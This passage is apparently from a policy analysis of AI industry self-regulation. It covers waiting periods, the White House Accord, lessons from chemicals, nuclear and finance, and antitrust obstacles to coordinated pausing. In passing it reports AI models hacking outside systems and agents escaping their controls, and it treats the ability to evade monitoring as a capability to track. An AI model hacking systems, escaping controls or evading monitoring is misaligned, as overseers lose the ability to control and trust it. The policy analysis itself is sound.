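| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
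|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it would apply to every small improvement in a model. Lifland called even the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thought it would give a company some useful practice.

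He was less impressed by the six-week delay, which he estimated would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company will have better methods when pretraining begins. Amodei, by contrast, called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

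Lifland estimates how much later the world will face dangerous AI, whereas Amodei is talking about Anthropic's position against its rivals. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how such a delay might affect a developer. With the value Gan chose for the importance of timing, a developer that finished six weeks after two equal rivals would have about a 31 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three finished together. If the delay shrank to two or three days by the end of the race, the disadvantage would almost disappear.

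The delay's purpose, however, was to protect the weights and improve alignment, so it would be unfair to judge it only by the time it gains. Six weeks of security work could matter a great deal if someone was about to try to steal the weights. But better security also protects Anthropic, because stolen weights would give a competitor the company's most valuable property. As with OpenAI's pause in August, the company had selfish reasons to be careful, so the delay is weaker evidence that a developer will sacrifice its own interests for the public's.

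### What the companies released in the same weeks

The companies kept launching products throughout the autumn. On the day Brockman signed the Accord, OpenAI held its developer conference and introduced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster testing, and the tests then went ahead without adequate security checks. By the end of November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

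This evidence does not prove that the calls for a slowdown were insincere. The companies had probably begun work on their November models before Amodei published his essay. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is also based mostly on data from the preceding year. A slowdown that began in September would show up mainly in models whose training started later, most of which will not appear until 2027. The emails are stronger evidence about the period before the break-in, when OpenAI's executives knew about a security problem and still pressed for speed.

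OpenAI did postpone selling shares to the public. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may make restraint easier, because a company without public shareholders has fewer people demanding quick growth. It did not leave OpenAI short of money, though. Basu reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

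### Did restraint spread?

A race to the top depends on rivals copying good practice. Amodei stresses that it does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Events in autumn 2026 offer some evidence that rivals do copy good practice. Within four days of Amodei's essay, the head of Anthropic's closest rival promised to copy embedded evaluators, and within three weeks five of the leading developers had promised to accept outside assessments of some kind.

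But the developers may have been reacting to the same events rather than to each other. The Hugging Face break-in frightened the whole industry, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. OpenAI had slowed work on Astra in August, a month before Amodei's essay, so it can't have been following his example. Anthropic, which wanted to lead by example, went ahead with selling shares while OpenAI held back. Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine but treats Anthropic's decision as a sign that they come second to his commercial ambitions.

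Amodei's account relies mainly on the preferences of recruits, and the evidence about them still comes mostly from Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but sees how it could mislead companies. A candidate who wants to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise one of its safety practices, and the company that loses the candidate may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. This mistake might even be useful for safety, since the rival adopts the practice anyway, but the benefit would not last if the rival later found that it could hire just as well without the practice.

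Mowshowitz's stronger objection is that when Anthropic tries to lead the field so that its example will influence rivals, it draws them into a faster race towards superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the influence justifies the added speed. Amodei admits that a company can improve others' practices to some extent without being in front. This weakens the case for staying in the lead, because the extra influence gained by leading has to justify the extra speed.

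Karpf suspects that Anthropic's proposals protect its lead. He argues that all of them benefit the company, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. His suspicion has some basis, because the leader would stay ahead if every developer slowed down equally, and a law requiring what Anthropic already does would impose new costs only on others. But it doesn't explain the six-week delay as well, because a company that wanted only to keep its lead would not give up part of it before its rivals had agreed to anything. Amodei also wants a federal law to let states pass stricter rules and to preserve companies' ordinary liability for harm, both of which would apply to Anthropic too.

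The evidence so far suggests that AI companies mostly adopted only the forms of restraint that demanded little of them. Rivals endorsed outside evaluation, which costs a rich company very little, while the executives who had called for a slowdown signed an agreement that placed no limit on the speed of development. Advocates of mandates would have predicted roughly this outcome. Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence against them, although nobody outside the company can yet say how much it lost by waiting. The government is also partly to blame, because the companies had asked for help with coordination and the president offered them an arrangement in which they would police themselves. Lifland thinks that even a strict American limit would be too little, because making the risk very small would take many years and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China.

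### What to look for in 2027

The three explanations predict different behaviour once circumstances change, above all if Anthropic loses its lead.

| Event | If there is a race to the top | If restraint is cheap | If Anthropic is protecting its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law requires a waiting period | Rivals adopt one, including when it is costly | Rivals adopt a short one or none | Rivals have no reason to adopt one |
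| The wait holds up an important project at Anthropic | Anthropic keeps it | Anthropic shortens it or makes an exception | Anthropic keeps it while it is comfortably ahead |
| A rival overtakes Anthropic | Anthropic keeps the wait | Anthropic keeps it if it still costs little | Anthropic drops it |

The last row is the most useful for judging Karpf's criticism, because a company that stays slow after falling behind cannot be doing so to protect a lead.

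Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so their price may also show how much investors think a delay costs. On Gan's figures, arriving six weeks late would reduce a developer's expected value by about 3 per cent. If Anthropic announced another six-week delay and its shares fell about 3 per cent more than other technology shares, investors would seem to regard the delay as a real sacrifice. A single fall would be weak evidence, because a newly listed share can easily move 3 per cent in a day for other reasons, but similar falls after several announcements would be more convincing.

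Outsiders will find the waiting period harder to check than a delayed release, since they don't know when a company finishes training a model or when its researchers start using it. Anthropic will presumably also decide for itself which models advance the frontier, as OpenAI did when it decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The embedded evaluators could settle both matters by publishing, for each new model, the dates when training ended and when researchers first used it to build something better.

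## Industry self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and finance

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have regulated themselves for decades, whereas the companies that signed the White House Accord have only begun to do so. The older industries' record helps test the premise that only a uniform, enforced rule changes what companies do.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

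In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry. The share of people with a favourable view of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). The main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

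The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never used its power to expel a member.

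King and Lenox tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other companies. They used the reports on toxic emissions that US factories had to file from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by the difference between its actual emissions and what they estimated a facility of its size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year.

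Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster. They improved significantly more slowly in two of the four statistical models. The difference was not significant in the other two, which controlled for lasting differences between companies or facilities, so their estimates relied only on the few that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look worse at the start.

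The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved.

A poor performer could also join to hide among better companies. The programme seems to have protected reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one company did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up the programme. But an association can protect its members' reputations without reducing their pollution.

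The results for accidents are better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before the programme required outside checks. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This is good evidence that an unenforced code can change behaviour, but weaker evidence that a code can make companies act against their interests, because explosions also destroy the owner's equipment. Even the lower estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

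The advantage did not last. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant effect of membership on accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme may have mainly helped its early members, or that other companies had caught up.

### What outside certification changed

From 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting and pursuing goals, but the company does not have to meet any particular level of emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). The Accord gives its outside auditors a similar task.

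Two studies compared members with non-members before and after the programme introduced third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results cast doubt on King's later claim, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that his research had helped the programme achieve its promise. Nobody has yet made a similar comparison for AI companies' pledges.

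Certification may have added little to Responsible Care because government rules already covered most of the programme's original activities. The share covered rose from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002. Defenders of Anthropic's rewritten policy hope government rules will similarly expand to cover voluntary AI safety commitments, though the figures do not show that Responsible Care caused the new laws.

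### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. They feared that another accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country, because the country could get electricity from other sources. One chief executive told his peers that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

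INPO's inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, examine equipment, procedures, management and workers' knowledge. Once a year INPO gathers the chief executives in a closed meeting and shows them every company's grade, from one to five. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". INPO used to circulate its inspection reports throughout the industry, but its inspectors softened their criticism to spare the executives. It now sends each report only to the plant's owner, which makes the reports franker but prevents the public from reading them.

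The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO can do when a company resists:

1. Inspectors found that managers were not enforcing standards and that head office was not supporting the necessary changes.
2. A year later they found serious problems again.
3. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the owner's chief executive and met him privately, but the next inspection still found many problems.
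4. INPO convened a panel from the industry, which harshly criticised the senior managers.
5. The owner's board pushed its top managers into early retirement, and their successors made the changes.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but the commission's co-chairman wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

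Careless operators also pay more for insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that the industry's mutual insurer covers only INPO members and uses the inspections to set premiums. Because the operators own the insurer together, they share the cost of each other's accidents. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the comparison, but he acknowledges that a commercial insurer already covered operators before Three Mile Island. Since 1975, Congress has also required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant if the damage exceeds the owner's insurance.

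Reactors have become much more reliable. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the 1980s, and the average later fell to zero. It is uncertain how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined and there are no non-members for comparison. Federal oversight also changed after the accident, larger companies took over many plants, and operators had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Peach Bottom is therefore better evidence of INPO's power than the averages are.

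New reactor companies may test the influence of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, though several said they might join later. Most of the nine have never built a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also plans fewer inspections, partly because it considers the industry's own safety culture strong. If INPO's influence depends on the regulator, fewer inspections could weaken both INPO and federal oversight.

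### Finance: self-regulation that the law requires

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which Hassabis would model an AI standards body, is a private organisation that regulates American brokers. Its members cannot realistically leave, unlike those of Responsible Care and INPO. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA writes rules that bind members with the force of law and enforces them directly. A firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and then to a federal court. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

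FINRA can fine or expel a firm. Expulsion puts most brokers out of business, according to the Cato Institute, whereas a chemical company that left its trade association could keep making chemicals.

The SEC supervised less closely in its early years, when its chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation fell short of what the market needed, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power over the private regulators' rules and penalties.

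Even then FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, failed badly. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on its Nasdaq market avoided certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide at investors' expense. Two years later the SEC censured the association for failing to police the dealers. Membership was compulsory and the association could impose real penalties, but it was too close to the dealers to do so, and outsiders with access to price data had to expose the problem.

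Closer supervision can slow self-regulation down. A federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. The Cato Institute argues that the more power a private regulator has, the more government review the Constitution requires, and that this review brings back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid.

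### Five conditions, and how AI companies compare

King and Lenox attribute INPO's success to the small number of companies, the limited competition between them and the regulator's power to punish. They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The three industries suggest five conditions in all:

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Finance | Frontier AI |
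|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's failure visibly harms the others | Yes, through reputation | Yes, it could close every plant | Sometimes | Partly |
| Few firms | No | Yes | No | Yes, within the United States |
| Inspection | Outside audits of management systems since 2005 | By peers and government | By FINRA and the SEC | Mostly at the company's discretion |
| Real sanctions | Expulsion, never used in the programme's first decades | Premiums, pressure and federal shutdown | Fines and expulsion | None under the Accord |
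| Credible threat of law | Yes, after Bhopal | Yes | Yes | Unpredictable |

Three industries are too few to show which of the five conditions are essential, particularly as nuclear power meets all of them. But finance suggests that an industry with many firms can regulate itself if the law requires them to take part.

Trout argues that AI developers share a reputation much as nuclear operators do, so a disaster at one could set back all of them. But he thinks governments increasingly regard AI as too important to let fail. Taylor and Wolak similarly argue that banks face less risk of an industry-wide shutdown than reactors do because people consider finance essential. A developer that expects government to protect the industry has less reason to police its rivals.

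The small number of leading developers is more encouraging. Lawfare noted in April 2026 that every major American developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, though Trout thinks the forum is still very far from resembling INPO. Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more hopeful about such bodies. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they draw on aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary initiatives can make good use of companies' expertise and resources.

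Inspection is harder in AI than in nuclear power. An engineer who visits another utility's reactor learns little that would win customers from it, but an OpenAI engineer inside Anthropic might learn how to build a better model. AI inspectors therefore have to come from outside the industry, where expertise is scarce. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) adds that companies decide what evaluators may see, and that there is no settled science for measuring what frontier models can do.

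Thomas reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, then lifted the controls after informal negotiations. The threat of government intervention can support self-regulation only if companies know that following the industry's rules will protect them, and an improvised intervention like this one does not give them that assurance.

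### Speed and the prize for being first

These institutions developed slowly. Responsible Care took more than 15 years to require outside certification. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. Reactors run for decades, so lessons from one inspection still apply at the next, while AI companies release new models every few months. A three-year certificate would outlast several generations of models.

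Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying not individual models but a company's processes and continuous monitoring. This would cope better with rapid change, but Responsible Care also certified processes, with no detectable benefit. INPO also tracks results, such as unplanned shutdowns. An AI industry body might similarly count how often agents escape their controls, if companies could not hide the incidents.

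A more serious difference between nuclear operators and AI developers is how much they gain by being first. For most of INPO's history, government set the price of nuclear electricity, so an operator had little to gain by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak warn that this changes when plants sell into open markets. At a normal price of about $55 per megawatt-hour and running costs of $15, a 1,000-megawatt plant earns about $40,000 an hour above those costs. In Texas in 2011, the price reached $3,000. At that price, the same plant would earn nearly $3 million an hour, and its owner would be tempted to postpone a safety shutdown.

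AI developers face that temptation constantly. In Gan's model, competition for commercial leadership is the main reason they do not slow down. The prospect of embarrassment in front of other chief executives is unlikely to outweigh the rewards of leading the market. Brokers also compete hard, but they submit to FINRA because they would otherwise lose the right to do business.

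## Whether AI companies could bind one another by agreement

FINRA's power over brokers comes from a law, but rivals can also bind themselves by contract. If AI developers agreed on a limit and could punish any member that broke it, each could slow down without falling behind the others, and Congress would not have to act. Such an agreement would need a limit that members can measure, a way to detect and punish breaches, permission under antitrust law, and enough members for the limit to matter. The White House Accord falls well short because it has no limit on pace and no penalty.

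### Three proposals

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis called for a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA. Developers would at first share new models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and he hoped it would be running by the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown (Semafor, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026). The voluntary reviews could later become a requirement for selling a model at all (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026).

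By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body of this kind. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cited a CNN report that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the talks had been under way for several weeks. They therefore began before Amodei's call for pacing, not in response to it.

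Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to limit capability itself. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In November he proposed "common limits", which developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Further limits would follow the first. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) noted that Altman quickly endorsed the idea.

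An older scheme sets out the procedure in more detail. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and reduce the risk.
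5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

If every company pauses when one finds a problem, the company that found it does not fall behind. But a company in second place might welcome a failed test that stops the leader, and the leader would have more reason to test less rigorously. The scheme therefore depends on testers who do not work for any of the companies.

### A limit that everyone can measure

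Pachocki would base the first limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. He expects transformative new capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At 0.70, predicting the next piece of text is on average about as uncertain as picking between two equally likely options.

Perplexity has an advantage over a cap on computing power, because a company that trains more efficiently can get a stronger model from the same chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from a METR staff member making this point. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

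The companies would first have to calculate a model's loss the same way. Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70. If the other splits it into 1,625, its loss per token is 0.56, and it appears to be far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would solve this, provided everyone used the same passage.

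Other problems are harder to fix. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the search for shared measures but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining. According to his figures, reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

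Kaplan's second objection is that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

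He would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these together, but they require more judgement. Anthropic and METR spent months this year on whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. In a binding agreement, a dispute like that would decide whether a company had to stop work, so the members would need to name someone in advance to settle it.

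The exchange did produce some cooperation. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures although they show competitors where the company stands, and Kaplan published those of Anthropic, its closest rival, twelve days later. This is a small example of a race to the top, but neither company has yet agreed to stop at any particular loss figure.

### Catching a breach in time

Members also need to discover a breach before the cheater gains a decisive lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calls the time available the response window, which shrinks during a pause as compute grows. Gan models two countries, but the version in which they start even also fairly approximates companies only a few months apart.

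In the model, growth in compute doubles the capacity for research every year. Suppose that both sides stop at the same level, and that a cheat needs as much secret progress as full-speed research would make in the first 12 months. Call this amount of progress 1. A project that starts a year into the pause has twice the capacity, so after *t* months it has made progress of

2 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1).

This reaches 1 when 2^(*t*/12) = 1.5, so *t* is about 7.0 months. A project that starts after two years has four times the initial capacity and needs 3.9 months.

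Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on. If discovery is equally likely at any moment, the 32 per cent chance of detection that deters cheating in Gan's example corresponds to these average times to discovery:

| Secret project starts | Months needed for a decisive lead | Average months to discovery that would deter it |
|---|---|---|
| At the beginning of the pause | 12.0 | 31 |
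| After 12 months | 7.0 | 18.3 |
| After 24 months | 3.9 | 10 |

Inspections that find breaches faster cost more. At Gan's assumed cost, inspections that would find a breach in less than 18 months on average cost at least as much as the two sides gain from cooperating. The agreement therefore lasts 12.4 months. If a six-month advantage were decisive, which seems plausible for companies, the agreement could not begin. Halving the cost of inspection would let it begin, and by Gan's formula it would then last about 11 months.

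It is also easier to deter a company from cheating than to stop one that cheats anyway. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a company that cheated would succeed about two times in three. To reduce that to one time in ten at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to find breaches in about five months on average, which would require far more inspection than either side would pay for.

The payoffs and costs are invented, so the dates are only illustrative. The finding that the window shrinks is sounder, since it depends only on compute growing. Companies could slow the shrinking by agreeing to limit chip purchases as well as research, though they need chips to serve customers. Companies also have some advantages over countries. Embedded evaluators already work at Anthropic, which should make further inspection cheaper, and employees who move between companies bring news of secret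 projects. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities, an evaluator is most useful if it can see a company's unreleased models.

### What a defector would lose

In Gan's game, the only punishment is that the other side resumes racing. A contract could add a financial penalty. If a cheat that is caught pays a penalty *F* on top of ending up in the race, the chance of discovery must be at least

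0.7 / (2.2 + *F*).

With no penalty this is 32 per cent. A penalty of 2.2, equal to what an undetected cheat gains over an open race, halves it to 16 per cent. If inspection costs the same as before, the shortest workable window then falls from 6.9 months to 3.1, so an agreement could begin even if a six-month lead were decisive. Penalties and inspection can therefore partly replace each other. Companies could deposit the penalty money with a neutral party at the start, as Tan proposed for developers that deploy AI without certification.

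The standards body would at first have few ways to punish a company that broke the agreement. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless companies have to fix the faults the testers find. The body could publicise violations, but bad publicity harms a company much less than losing the market. Members could agree to deny a defector chips or cloud computing, but an organised boycott of a competitor may violate antitrust law. They could also agree to financial penalties, but a court is unlikely to enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, so companies could not rely on those penalties until they knew the agreement was legal.

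### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm, but condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are the standard example, because rivals that produce less can usually charge more. A pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

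A safety motive may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company that tested this would risk years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general.

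The risk depends on how companies arrange the pause, as Felstead shows for the different versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | What holds a company to it |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, since there is no agreement | Public pressure |
| Each signs a contract with a shared auditor, which triggers pauses | Intermediate | Its contract with the auditor |
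| Developers promise one another to pause | High | Its contract with its rivals |

The features that would make an agreement work, such as notification, verification and penalties, are also evidence that an agreement exists. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones companies could adopt individually. Doing so is legally safer but leaves each company free to withdraw.

Antitrust law is more lenient towards technical standards. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and to organisations that develop standards. If such a venture or organisation notifies the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses rather than triple that amount. The protection for standards organisations covers writing a standard and testing whether products meet it, so it suits a common test for dangerous capabilities.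 But the limit on damages protects only the standards organisation, not the companies that take part in it. The protection for joint ventures generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a pause would.

This distinction explains most of the apparent disagreement between Altman, who saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption, and Amodei, who thinks some coordination needs government help. Altman's view holds for a company's own precautions and probably for shared tests, while Amodei's plan also includes common limits on speed, so a company can hold both views. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together.

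Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Another senior US official was more open and said that enforcers needed to hear more about the collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. As that title indicates, the EU's antitrust chief sees competition as reducing the risk from AI. An agreement that US enforcers accepted could still break EU law. The Justice Department and the commission were revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

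Congress has considered going further. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one attempt in September. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. That suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that protects the public could also protect the leaders' market share.

The legal danger is real. On 18 September, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company over an alleged pact to slow development (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit*). By then, the companies had called for a slowdown but had not publicly agreed on one.

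Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, but many favoured official guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would remove much of the uncertainty, although it would not stop private plaintiffs or the states from suing. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

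### Developers outside the agreement

Gan's figures suggest that an agreement leaves much of the danger in place if a rival country stays outside it. If the rival is six months behind and keeps racing, the common limit that works best without a foreign rival lets it overtake after about 14 months. The best constant limit that preserves the lead leaves a 57 per cent chance of catastrophe worldwide, compared with 80 per cent if both countries race. More than half of the remaining danger comes from the rival. These results assume that the danger ends when the first country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human experts.

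Chinese developers are the most obvious gap. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Chinese company Moonshot surprised the industry in July 2026 with its model Kimi K3. Musk has proposed that American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones test each other's models, Rubio-Licht reports, but Trump has refused to work with China on AI safety. Altman would start with governments instead and has called for a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

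Published model weights create a further difficulty, because anyone can download a model and continue training it. Kaplan's figures for o1 show how much a model can improve without any change in its pretraining loss. A new company could therefore become a serious competitor by further training a downloaded model, without pretraining its own, and a limit on pretraining loss would not constrain it.

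Some American companies may not join either. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Meta rejects the idea that anyone should review models before release. Meta proposes instead to give the government access to partly trained models. Smaller companies have a different complaint. Pielemeier and colleagues cite a reply from Cohere, a Canadian developer, as part of competitors' pushback against the leaders' calls for regulation. Companies that are behind have good reason to ask who defines the rules, since a limit just above the leaders' current models would barely restrict the leaders now and would prevent anyone from passing them later.

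Giving smaller companies a vote would make the standards fairer but slow decisions down. It would also strengthen the standards' legal position, because the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects standards organisations only if their procedures are open and balance different interests. A limit that applied only above a high level of capability would spare most small companies, but it would have to apply automatically to any company that reached that level, even one that had never signed the agreement.

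### Whether such an agreement would be voluntary

A contract with a large deposit at stake would no longer be a voluntary commitment once a company had signed it, because courts would enforce it and no member could rewrite it alone. Companies could still choose whether to join, but they would have no real choice if they needed the standards body's approval to sell their models, as the stricter version of Hassabis's plan might require. The arrangement would then differ from a mandate only in that industry wrote the rules.

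Such a contract, if it worked, would show that developers can bind their rivals and that enforcement need not begin with a statute. It would still need government to settle its legality and probably to bring in companies that refused to sign. Pachocki seems to expect this, since he wants the companies' safety frameworks to develop into "widely mandated safety bars". Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term. A contract among willing companies might be quicker, but the companies that expect to gain most from racing have the least reason to sign it.

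## Laws that make developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks

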